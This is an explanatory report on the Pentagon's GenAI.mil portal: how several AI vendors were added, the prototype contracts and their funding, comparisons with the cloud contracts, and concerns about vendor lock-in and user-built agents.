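# The Pentagon's use of several AI vendors on GenAI.mil

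## What GenAI.mil is and what changed on 31 August 2026

GenAI.mil is the US Department of War's central web portal for commercial generative AI, the kind of software that produces text, code or images in answer to a typed request. The portal handles unclassified work only. It opened on 9 December 2025 with one model, a government version of Google's Gemini, and on 31 August 2026 the department added two more: OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government. ("Department of War" is a secondary title that President Trump gave the Department of Defense by executive order in September 2025. Only Congress can change the legal name, and "the Pentagon" means the same body.)

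James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, told a conference in September 2026 that only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, reported that Mazol called the models of that time "homebrew", built by the Air Force's research laboratory and other in-house teams. With GenAI.mil, the department turned to the companies that make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time.

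### Who uses the portal, and for what

More than 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors may log in to GenAI.mil. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth opened the portal to all of them at once in a launch-day memo. The tasks he had in mind included writing documents and doing research, according to Arroyo's (2025) summary of the memo, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*. The Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and Space Force have since adopted GenAI.mil as their preferred general AI system. By the end of August 2026, the department counted 1.7 million unique users.

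People use the portal mostly for paperwork. Officials expect them to use ChatGPT Mil for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and Grok for jobs such as researching the market before a purchase or managing supply chains. A person familiar with the work at OpenAI gave filling out travel forms as an example (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The portal has also begun to take in older tools. In June 2026, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced that GAMECHANGER, the department's search application for its own policies, would move there (CDAO, 2026).

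The Pentagon does its targeting and secret intelligence work on systems other than GenAI.mil. The Maven Smart System, the command-and-control software that Palantir built for the Pentagon, is a separate programme, and the department is putting frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks under separate agreements. The distinction is easy to miss because officials talk about all of this work together. On the day GenAI.mil launched, Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, spoke of organisational, intelligence and warfighting uses, although the portal could not hold classified information at the time.

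### Who runs it

In its announcement, the War Department (2025) credited the launch to the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a team inside the Office of Research and Engineering, but CDAO claims the launch in its own history. The accounts are broadly compatible because the deputy secretary had placed CDAO under Research and Engineering in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Michael, who is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer, heads Research and Engineering, and Cameron Stanley heads CDAO.

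In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and on 13 November the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), a summary of the official announcement, says existing programmes and partnerships will continue "uninterrupted under the new banner". It lists Maven and the War Data Platform among the programmes the office supports. It leaves out GenAI.mil, but the general promise presumably covers the portal too. The contracts and most writing about the portal predate the change, so readers will usually see the name CDAO.

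It has become harder to find out who is responsible for what in the office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's website now lists two officials, Stanley and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes, where earlier versions listed more. Pentagon spokespeople did not provide a current organisation chart.

### Four terms

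Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is unclassified government information that law or policy protects from open release. For example, a soldier's medical record is not classified, but a clerk may not paste it into the public version of ChatGPT.

The Pentagon assigns each cloud system an Impact Level based on the sensitivity of the data it may hold. All three products on GenAI.mil are at IL5, the highest level for sensitive unclassified information. IL5 covers CUI, so a system at that level could hold the medical record. A secret operations plan would need IL6 or IL7, the levels the department names for classified networks.

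Accreditation is the official decision, after security testing, that a system may handle data at a given level. This can take months, as it did for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that the model was coming to the portal. By mid-June OpenAI was giving "early July" as the date, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). It arrived on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described as months of security testing. The public version of ChatGPT was available throughout. Such delays matter for the question of dependence, because a rival product is of little use in an emergency if the department still has to test and approve it.

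Vendor lock is a buyer's inability to leave a vendor without great expense or delay. Suppose a logistics office spends a year saving its methods in Grok as "playbooks", the product's term for reusable sets of working knowledge. If Grok is then removed from the portal, the office can still use ChatGPT and Gemini, but it has to rebuild the playbooks unless it can export them in a form that another product can read. To that extent, the office is locked in to Grok even when the portal offers three vendors, so counting the models on the portal does not measure vendor lock.

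### The announcements of 31 August

The department put out two press releases that Monday, first on ChatGPT Mil and then on Grok for Government. It announced that both products were launching that day on GenAI.mil, accredited for CUI at IL5. ChatGPT Mil came with chat, file handling, projects and custom GPTs (versions of the chatbot set up by a user for a particular task), with other features to follow. Grok came with a choice of reasoning modes, workspaces and the playbooks. Both companies already had contracts with CDAO, worth up to $200 million each, and the releases announced no new funding.

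The launch took place on 31 August 2026, though readers have often dated it to September because many reports appeared then. Sources also differ on the name of Grok's vendor. The department calls it Starshield AI, which is part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. CDAO signed its 2025 contract with xAI, Musk's AI company, which SpaceX later absorbed, and some accounts still use the name xAI. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) uses "SpaceXAI".

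Anthropic's model, Claude, was notably absent. Officials had promised it for the portal in 2025, but a dispute over the limits Anthropic wanted to set on military use ended the plan.

### What officials gave as the purpose

In its release on Grok, the Department of War wrote that the addition gives personnel another top-tier tool, "eliminating vendor lock and promoting a vibrant American AI ecosystem." In its release on ChatGPT, the department wrote that the new model, alongside those already on the portal, "establishes a robust, multi-model ecosystem for the warfighter," but did not mention vendor lock. The same day, an unnamed official told the trade publication DefenseScoop that the department "will continue to build an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock."

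These statements don't quite agree, because "eliminating" describes a finished job and "will continue to build" describes one still under way. The official's version is easier to believe. With a second and third model on the portal, people have alternatives, but how easily they could switch depends on things that neither release covers, such as whether they can move files, custom assistants and saved instructions from one product to another.

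When GenAI.mil launched in December 2025, the Pentagon already planned to add models from companies other than Google. The launch announcement called Gemini "the first of several" models. CDAO by then had contracts with four companies, and Michael confirmed on launch day that other firms' products would follow, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025). The press has often said that the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to avoid depending on one company, which can suggest that it had settled on Google and then changed its mind. The press explanation is a reasonable reading of "vendor lock" and may well be right, but it puts that aim above others that officials named in the same documents, including productivity and the White House's AI Action Plan.

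The plan to use several vendors predates the trouble with Anthropic, but the stated reason for it, avoiding vendor lock, seems newer. The launch announcement says a lot about dominance and efficiency but doesn't mention vendor lock. The term appears in the Grok release nearly nine months later, after the department had spent half a year trying to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. The two may be connected, though no official quoted that day linked them.

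### Four possible reasons

Having several vendors might solve other problems besides lock-in. The simplest argument for it is that the department needs a substitute if a vendor fails, withdraws or falls out with the government. The official who spoke to DefenseScoop came close to making this argument by promising "long-term flexibility". Evidence that an office can move its work from one model to another quickly and without losing much would support it.

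Another aim is to match models to tasks. Vincent's account of the August additions lists this aim first, saying personnel could apply the technical strengths of each provider's model to specialised missions. Lopez's article for the Pentagon's own news service, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, makes the more modest claim that users can now get "a first, second and third opinion." In September 2026, Stanley gave a further reason to match models to tasks, saying that computing capacity is scarce and the department should use models of the right size for each job. The two press releases do little to show that the models differ in ways that matter. Neither compares the products on any task, and both give logistics as an example use for the new tool.

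A buyer with three approved suppliers also has bargaining power. It can press each of them on price and on terms, which here include the vendor's say over how the military uses its model. None of the official statements of 31 August mentions this, and buyers seldom announce it. It has to be inferred from how the department behaved when a vendor refused its terms, and from what the others then accepted.

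By contrast, the department is open about supporting American AI firms. The Grok release mentions this aim in the same sentence as vendor lock, and the official quoted by DefenseScoop praised "the resilient American technology stack". The department could achieve this aim by paying several companies for products that are used entirely separately, even if no one could switch between them.

The reasons for using several vendors conflict more than the official language suggests. Products can substitute for one another only if they do the same job, but choosing them for fit means that each does something the others do badly. If analysts come to rely on Grok for work that only Grok does well, the department gains a better tool but loses a fallback. Bargaining power also depends on substitution, because a threat to leave a vendor is credible only if the department could tolerate leaving.

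### Timeline

- **June and July 2025:** CDAO signs a contract with OpenAI, then others with Anthropic, Google and xAI.
- **14 August 2025:** The deputy secretary places CDAO under Research and Engineering.
- **9 December 2025:** GenAI.mil opens with Gemini.
- **January 2026:** Hegseth announces that Grok will join the department's AI tools.
- **9 February 2026:** OpenAI announces that ChatGPT is coming to the portal.
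- **February and March 2026:** Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon designates the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that its products endanger national security systems, and Anthropic sues.
- **Late August 2026:** A federal judge rules the designation unlawful.
- **31 August 2026:** ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government go live on GenAI.mil.
- **11 September 2026:** The Pentagon is about to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, with October as the target, as Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports.
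- **24 September 2026:** Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports a senior official's new figure for use of the portal.
- **13 November 2026:** CDAO becomes the Super Intelligence Office.
- **24 November 2026:** DefenseScoop reports that the renamed office has removed most of its leadership from its website.

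## The four contracts worth up to $200 million each

In mid-2025, CDAO signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but the department committed only about $2 million to each company at signing. The $200 million ceiling, which press accounts of the portal tend to quote, is therefore a poor guide to spending.

### What CDAO ordered

The OpenAI award came first. The Department of Defense's daily contract list, *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), describes the work as prototypes of frontier AI for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". ("Enterprise" is Pentagon language for office work such as personnel, purchasing and budgets.) The next day, a CDAO official said OpenAI would "prototype agentic workflows", according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). An agentic workflow is a chain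 of tasks that AI software carries out largely by itself, such as reading a request for spare parts, checking the stock and drafting the order. The same official promised deals with other frontier companies within weeks, so CDAO was already planning for several suppliers.

The other three awards followed on 14 July. CDAO (2025) presented the four awards together as a way to speed up the military's adoption of AI and to teach the companies about national security work. Albon (2025) pointed out in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that CDAO named no missions. CDAO had tried something similar on a smaller scale when it set up the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell in December 2024. According to the 315th Airlift Wing, it picked 15 possible uses of generative AI and planned frontier AI pilots for four of them, two in warfighting and two in management.

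| Vendor | Company that signed | Award announced | Ceiling | Committed at signing | Listed end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | 16 June 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 15 June 2027 |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | 14 July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 14 July 2027 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | 14 July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 14 July 2027 |
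| xAI | AIQ Phase LLC | 14 July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 14 July 2027 |

The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists AIQ Phase but does not mention xAI. CDAO listed xAI as its fourth vendor that same day, so xAI almost certainly signed through AIQ Phase.

Sources disagree about how long the contracts last. The department's notices gave July 2026 as the estimated completion date for all four, and Breaking Defense contrasted the OpenAI award with big IT contracts that spread a headline sum over many years. But Anthropic called its award a two-year agreement, and later records support that. HigherGov, a private website that republishes federal award data, has a page for each contract. The end date on the OpenAI page (*HQ08832590012*) has moved from June 2026 to June 2027. The pages for Google (*HQ08832590013*), Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*) and AIQ Phase (*HQ08832590015*)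 already listed July 2027 a month after signing.

The official notices run to a few lines each. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) gave much more detail that September. It drew on over 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily blacked out, which the news organisation obtained after suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Besides supplying software, all four companies agreed to comment on the department's AI strategy, brief officials on where the technology is heading, forecast the risks of coming models and send engineers to tabletop exercises, which simulate real-world scenarios. In return, the department may give them test data and briefings on its missions and its plans for adopting AI.

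Companies that advise a buyer on strategy can steer the buyer towards products like their own. Having four advisers instead of one reduces this risk, but all four gain if the military buys more AI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products.

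### How a prototype agreement works

All four awards are prototype "other transaction" agreements, so called because the law allows some agencies to make deals other than standard contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. They are legally binding, as Calibre Defence's *Anthropic awarded DoD agreement for frontier AI* explains, but exempt from many of the rules on traditional contracts. Officials and reporters still usually call them contracts.

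To see the difference, suppose CDAO wants an AI tool that drafts supply orders. In an ordinary procurement it would go roughly like this:

1. CDAO writes down what it needs, invites offers and scores them against criteria it has published.
2. It awards a contract made up largely of standard clauses from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook. These cover matters such as accounting, audits and rights in data.
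3. A losing bidder may protest to the Government Accountability Office, which has up to 100 days to decide. Work often stops in the meantime.
4. If CDAO later wants a much larger quantity than the contract allows, it normally holds another competition.

With a prototype agreement, the steps are different:

1. CDAO describes the problem and invites companies to propose ways of solving it. It can choose several.
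2. It negotiates terms with each company separately. Most of the rulebook does not apply, so the two sides can write their own clauses on data, intellectual property and permitted uses.
3. The Government Accountability Office generally will not hear a complaint about who won. It will consider whether the agency was entitled to use this kind of agreement at all.
4. The company builds and tests the tool, often for a fixed sum at each milestone.
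5. If the prototype succeeds, CDAO may buy the tool in quantity from the same company without a new competition, provided that it chose the company competitively to begin with.

The last step, a production award without further competition, matters most for vendor lock. The Navy took that step on the day the department announced the OpenAI award, giving the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton up to $96 million for shipboard wireless networks under the exception for work that follows a prototype. The four AI agreements appear to meet the condition that the prototype stage be competed, since HigherGov lists them all as competed, though without a number of bidders. CDAO could then place production orders with all four companies or with only one, and a fifth company might get no chance to bid.

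These agreements carry a further condition, usually met by giving a significant role to a "nontraditional" defence contractor. HigherGov lists that ground for all four. A company counts as nontraditional if it has not recently done defence work under the full federal cost-accounting rules. A large, established supplier can therefore qualify, even one like Google, whose vice president for federal business, Kelly (2025), wrote of the company's "long-standing collaboration with the Pentagon".

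The two sides can also change the terms after signing. The Intercept found later versions with extra deliverables, which the government had blacked out. The department and Anthropic fell out over one such expansion, to classified networks. OpenAI agreed to expanded terms on 6 February 2026 and again on 27 February, when it accepted use on classified networks.

Outsiders cannot always tell which terms are in force. One of the documents released in the lawsuit called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they seldom turn down a request. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that this was the signed contract but withdrew the confirmation hours later, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI said the text was a draft and that the company had rejected the phrase. The Pentagon said no active contract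 with OpenAI contains it. They may well be right, but neither had provided the final text when the article appeared.

### Ceiling, obligation and payment

A ceiling is the most the department may spend under an agreement. An obligation is money it has legally committed to the company. The department pays later, typically after accepting what the company delivers.

A hypothetical agreement with the same $200 million ceiling as OpenAI's shows how the ceiling, obligations and payments differ. CDAO obligates $2 million at signing to cover four milestones of $500,000 each. The company receives the first $500,000 when it delivers a first working version. If CDAO likes the result and orders a $30 million trial, obligations rise to $32 million, leaving $168 million under the ceiling. If CDAO orders nothing more after the first four milestones, the company collects $2 million in total and has no claim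 on the other $198 million.

The department initially obligated $1,999,998 to each company, or $7,999,992 in all, about 1% of the combined $800 million ceiling. Some coverage treated the ceilings as money spent. Biometric Update's *Pentagon invests $1 billion in commercial AI for national security missions* also rounded the total up in its headline, although the article put the awards at "nearly $800 million".

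How much an agency commits on the first day of a contract depends largely on how it plans to order the work, so a small first commitment does not show that the Pentagon was lukewarm about AI. Ordinary contracts often start with small commitments too. In the July list that includes three of the AI awards, the Air Force hired Alutiiq Operations Services to help run Tinker Air Force Base for up to $464 million and obligated $15,000. The Army, by contrast, obligated the whole $9.97 million for a building renovation at once.

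Later funding is less clear. By 31 March 2026, when the government last changed the OpenAI record that HigherGov republishes, the total had grown from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999. The extra dollar was probably a bookkeeping entry to register an amendment, though the page doesn't include a reason. HigherGov's figures for the other three agreements date from August 2025 and match the original notices. CDAO may have committed far more since then, and could do so through other agreements.

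OpenAI has at least one other agreement with the military. In October 2025, US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, gave the company a one-year deal for "AI platform training". HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists its value as $3.5 million, all of it obligated. On the figures available for March 2026, this deal had committed more money to OpenAI than its contract worth up to $200 million had.

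### Who pays for the portal

There are reasons to doubt that the four contracts pay for GenAI.mil. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions them alongside the August launch but does not say that they cover it.

CDAO ordered prototypes, and in July 2025 it described everyday access to AI models as a separate effort. Staff at headquarters and the combatant commands were to get general-purpose models through an Army workspace that ran on Ask Sage's software, while other staff were to use models built into existing data platforms such as Maven. CDAO said it was working with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, on "AI production and compute resources".

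Google's opening $1,999,998 also looks too small to cover Gemini's use on the portal. It comes to about $1.18 for each of the 1.7 million people who had used the portal by the end of August 2026, when Gemini had been available for almost nine months. Unless Google was providing the service almost free, it was paid more than that. The extra money could still have come through the same agreement, since HigherGov's figure for Google predates the portal.

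A vendor could plausibly supply the Pentagon for almost nothing, because AI companies competed in 2025 to offer federal agencies nominal prices. GSA (2025) announced ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency in August and Grok at 42 cents in September. Google's price was 47 cents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s GSA seals major Google contract offering Gemini AI to agencies*. GSA called Google's package "Gemini for Government", which is also the name of the Google product on GenAI.mil. The shared name suggests a connection, but the Pentagon may not pay the GSA price, since a version that must meet military security rules and serve millions of people could easily have its own terms.

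The dates suggest that ChatGPT was added to GenAI.mil under the prototype agreement. OpenAI signed an expanded version of that agreement on 6 February 2026 and announced three days later that ChatGPT was coming to the portal. The portal product may be among the deliverables that the government redacted. If so, the expansion brought almost no new money at first, since the increase on record at the end of March was one dollar. However, ChatGPT did not go live until five months after that, and the department could have added funds in between.

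Nominal prices would make it cheap to keep three vendors on the portal, which helps limit vendor lock-in at first. They would also let each vendor gain users before it charges close to full cost. By the time prices rise, offices may have built their routines around a vendor's product.

### The cloud contracts as a blueprint

The Pentagon had already moved from one vendor to several for cloud computing, the rental of storage and processing power in a company's data centres. Rand Waldron, an Oracle vice president who oversees government cloud business, said the department's current cloud contract and an earlier one for the intelligence agencies were blueprints for buying AI. He said the Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic "with four model providers" (from Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*). The comparison is useful, though Waldron has an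 interest in it because Oracle is one of the cloud vendors.

In October 2019, the Pentagon awarded the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, to Microsoft alone. Amazon, which had lost, sued, and a judge halted the work in February 2020. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021, saying that its needs had changed. In December 2022 it replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which has Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as vendors.

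JWCC's four vendors share a single ceiling of $9 billion and must compete for individual orders. The Pentagon buys many ordinary things this way. In the July 2025 list, for instance, the Army picked two metal-finishing firms to compete for each order under a $9.8 million contract.

Unlike JWCC, the four AI agreements give each company its own $200 million ceiling, so spending more with Google does not reduce OpenAI's limit. JWCC also builds competition into the contract, while nothing in the published notices for the AI agreements requires CDAO to let the four companies compete for each task. CDAO can still choose to have them compete.

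Even with JWCC, the orders are needed to tell how evenly the work is spread, because the number of vendors does not show it. HigherGov's *HC105023D0002-W519TC25FA214* lists one order to Google, worth up to $3,685,628, for cloud services at several security levels, including secret. That is about 0.04% of the shared ceiling, so it doesn't indicate Google's overall share. A full count of orders by vendor still would not show whether offices ever move existing work from one cloud to another, which matters most for vendor lock. A department could divide its orders evenly among vendors while every office stayed with the first one it chose.

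Moving an application is hard because it comes to rely on the cloud it runs on. Engineers who built a logistics database on Amazon's cloud would have to copy the data, replace any Amazon-only services, reconnect the system to military networks and pass another security review. With JWCC, they can avoid a new vendor competition lasting months or years, but they still have to do the engineering. Waldron said defence officials were now asking cloud companies to make their systems connect with one another more easily, which suggests that having several vendors under contract had not solved the problem.

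When its relationship with Anthropic broke down in February 2026, the Pentagon had held contracts with three rival companies for at least seven months. Yet according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an official conceded at the time that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because the other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work. Michael later told an audience in Washington that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" on its classified systems. He said that connecting a model to those systems takes a lot of work, so he could not simply turn on a few others.

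The contracts saved time on the legal side. OpenAI accepted terms for classified use by amending its existing agreement, a deal its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "definitely rushed". Google and xAI soon reached follow-up agreements too, before the wider set of deals with eight companies in May. The technical work took much longer. On 10 September, more than six months after OpenAI's amendment, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move off Anthropic's models was complete, as Vincent reported. The work on Maven had finished months earlier.

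## Gemini as the only model, December 2025 to August 2026

For almost nine months, Gemini for Government was the only model on GenAI.mil. The department presented this as temporary from the start, and a menu on the site listed Grok, ChatGPT and Claude as coming soon. During those months, users saved chats, uploaded files and built agents, which are AI assistants that a user sets up with instructions, files and tools for a recurring task. When ChatGPT and Grok arrived, users had no obvious way to move that work to them.

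### An abrupt launch

On 9 December 2025, staff logged in to their government computers and saw a pop-up with a GenAI.mil logo and the line "I want YOU to use AI". A senior Army official quoted in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* said people in the office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. Others suspected a cybersecurity test, according to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025). Posters around the Pentagon and an email from Hegseth confirmed that the tool was real. He told everyone to log in, learn the tool and "incorporate it into your workflows immediately".

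The War Department promised free training in its launch announcement, and the site had a training page. But more than a week later, people told DefenseScoop that they had seen no comprehensive guide or formal training, only a ban on uploading personal data. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit decided not to use the portal until someone explained what tasks it was for.

Opinions of Gemini varied. One senior Army official thought it was among the best models the military had provided. An infantry corporal gave it an outline of his company's standard procedures and found that its draft covered points he had missed. A reservist got passable 60-day training plans from it, though they lacked the military's doctrinal terms and contained some generic filler. These accounts come from a few mostly anonymous interviews, so they are weak evidence of how common each view was.

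Gemini could search Google before answering, and the department advertised this as a way to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce. A defence official called the feature "catastrophic for accuracy" because it was on by default and could mix web pages into answers that ought to rest on vetted documents. Both could be right, since web search helps with questions about recent news but can do harm when the answer has to come from one particular regulation. Users could turn the feature off, but the official doubted that beginners would know to look for the setting.

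Another official, who had worked on the department's earlier language models, said the portal looked like "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". ("Stovepiped" means closed off from one another.) The official said this more than eight months before the department promised, in its release on Grok, to eliminate vendor lock. The complaint was about several products, so adding two more would not by itself resolve it.

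### The end of NIPRGPT

Many of the new portal's users had been using NIPRGPT, a chatbot for the military's unclassified network. The Air Force Research Laboratory offered it free to units from June 2024, and about 700,000 people across the department tried it. That seems inconsistent with Mazol's statement that only about 80,000 people were using generative AI when the administration took office. His number matches the laboratory's count for NIPRGPT's first three months, so it may already have been out of date by January 2025.

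The Air Force never disclosed which models NIPRGPT ran on, but they reportedly included Gemini and Claude, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. If so, its users went from a tool with models from at least two vendors to a portal with only Gemini. The Army had blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025, citing concerns about cybersecurity and data handling.

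The Air Force had planned to close NIPRGPT in 2026, but after GenAI.mil opened, the service moved the date up to 31 December 2025, giving users three weeks to leave. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* describes the memo the service's data and AI office sent to staff. Chat histories and workspaces would disappear, and uploaded files would not move to GenAI.mil automatically. Users whose important material existed only in NIPRGPT were to "export or reconstitute it" themselves, although the Air Force had not given them an export tool. The Marine Corps, whose members also used NIPRGPT, offered help only "on an as-needed basis" for high-priority cases, its AI lead told DefenseScoop for *Marine Corps makes GenAI.mil its official enterprise AI platform*.

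The loss may have been modest, because the Air Force said that finished memos and slides should already be in its official records. That would leave mainly prompts, chats and half-finished work at risk. Still, this is the closest thing to a test of what happens when the department takes an AI tool away. Users had to move their own work on short notice, and nobody appears to have published how many hours that took. The Air Force ran NIPRGPT itself, so no company was trying to keep customers, but people can still get stuck in a tool if nobody has built a way to move their work out.

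The services then adopted GenAI.mil one after another. The Marine Corps made it its official general-purpose platform in January 2026, and the Navy went further, calling it "the mandated platform". By early February only the Coast Guard had not followed, DefenseScoop reported in *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Coast Guard belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and was developing its own tool, Ask Hamilton. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the change was "simplifying our capabilities", according to Executive Gov. It probably was, since several services had been paying for similar chatbots, but each one they closed left them with one fewer alternative if Gemini became unavailable.

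Gemini was the only model on the portal, but the department had others throughout this period. The Army kept CamoGPT, its experimental chatbot, and a separate Enterprise LLM Workspace with more than 23 commercial models, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out as Pentagon embraces more commercial genAI* (2026). The Marine Corps also continued to allow CamoGPT. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* was therefore wrong to call GenAI.mil the only approved AI platform in February. It also listed Grok as available on the portal more than six months before it was.

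### What Gemini offered

The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), a message to the whole service, lists what the portal could do that January. Users could type questions into a chat window, upload PDF, Word and plain-text files, and return to saved chats. For larger questions, a "deep research" mode ran a longer search and wrote up the results.

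Gemini could also answer questions from a user's own documents through retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If a supply sergeant uploads a 200-page manual and asks how long the unit must keep its receipts, the software searches the manual for passages about keeping records and sends them to the model with the question. The model then writes an answer from those passages. The sergeant can compare the answer with the manual, so it is easier to check than one based only on the model's training. Web search on the portal works in much the same way, using web pages instead of the manual.

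The rules on data were stricter than one might expect from the IL5 accreditation. At first the Marine Corps barred all personally identifiable information from the portal. By late November 2026, 36 categories were acceptable, including Social Security numbers, according to Semper Admin's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, an online guide for Marines. Health records are still barred.

Rugge and Schaeffer, who both worked on online training for the Marine Corps, reviewed the early version in *A first look at GenAI.mil*. They found that it quickly turned a PDF into a PowerPoint presentation, but they had to upload their files again for every new query. It also had no application programming interface (API), which would let other software use the model. By the time Schaeffer wrote a second review, *Improved but incomplete*, in DefenseScoop, Google had added an API, newer Gemini models and image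 generation. He reported that the API often failed to connect, and that Gemini could not produce a spreadsheet file or refer back to a user's earlier conversations.

These gaps were frustrating, but some of them made it easier to switch to another model. An assistant that has adapted over a year to how an officer likes briefings laid out is hard to give up. Gemini on the portal started afresh with each chat, so an officer who switched to ChatGPT lost little in that respect.

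### How a user makes an agent

Google added a tool called Agent Designer to the portal on 10 March 2026. Kelly (2026), in *Gemini for Government*, suggested using it to build agents that draft award submissions or break a large project into a checklist. The Department of War promised in *Launch of Agent Designer* that users would need "absolutely no coding experience".

The instructions that Google Cloud publishes for its commercial customers show how the tool works. Google now calls that version Workflow Builder, and the one on the portal may differ in its details. Suppose a battalion clerk wants help with after-action reports, which record the lessons of an exercise:

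1. The clerk chooses to create an agent and describes the job in ordinary language: ask for the notes from the exercise, sort them into what went well and what went badly, and draft a report in the battalion's format.
2. Gemini turns the description into a first version of the agent, with written instructions that the clerk can edit.
3. The clerk uploads reference files, such as a blank template and two good reports from last year, and selects any other data sources the agent may use.
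4. The clerk can choose a model for the agent. The choice is among Gemini models, with faster ones for simple questions and stronger ones for harder work.
5. In a preview window, the clerk tries the agent on some old notes. If it leaves out the equipment failures, the clerk adds an instruction to include them.
6. The clerk clicks "Create". The agent is then ready to use, and the clerk can share it with colleagues or have it run on a schedule.

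The agent is a saved set of instructions, files and settings that the software supplies to Gemini whenever someone uses the agent. Creating it does not involve training a new model.

Schaeffer found the portal's agents fairly limited. His could read public sources and uploaded files but could not reach email or the department's internal document sites, so the one he made to write a news brief each morning could not email it to anyone, even him. To share an agent, he had to add colleagues one by one, whereas commercial customers can send a link, according to Google Cloud's *Share an agent*.

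### More than 100,000 agents

By mid-April, less than five weeks after the agent-building tool appeared, Pentagon workers had built over 103,000 agents and used them in more than 1.1 million sessions, an official told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, 2026). A session is one use of one agent by one person. Some of the most popular agents drafted standard staff documents, including after-action reports.

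The totals work out to about 11 sessions per agent, but the typical agent probably had far fewer, because a popular agent can have thousands in a week. If 100 agents had 5,000 sessions each over the whole period, the others would average about six. The official put current use at about 180,000 sessions a week, or fewer than two per agent. That is slightly below the weekly average for the whole period, perhaps because many people tried the tool once out of curiosity.

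Staff built some of the agents in response to pressure from above. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary in Research and Engineering, said leaders were "cattle-driving" everything in GenAI.mil and described staff as "pressurized to use it". But he also described a short-handed team that had used the portal to write a report for Congress (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*). Such a team may depend on Gemini more than session counts show, because it no longer has enough people to do the work by hand.

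In June, CDAO said personnel had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of agents. It gave that figure when it announced that GAMECHANGER, the policy search application with more than 50,000 documents, was moving to the portal. CDAO closed the old application on 26 June and began loading the documents into the portal's AI tools, "starting with Gemini Enterprise". Users got a test version that day and were to get the full one later in the summer.

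The documents belong to the government, so CDAO can load them into ChatGPT and Grok as well, and the word "starting" implies that CDAO intends to. But someone has to build and test each connection. Until then, a staff officer who looks up policy every day has a good reason to stay with Gemini, even if another model writes better answers. This dependence could outlast the individual agents, because an office can rebuild its own agent in an afternoon but has to wait for CDAO to connect a department-wide service to another vendor.

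### Taking work to another vendor

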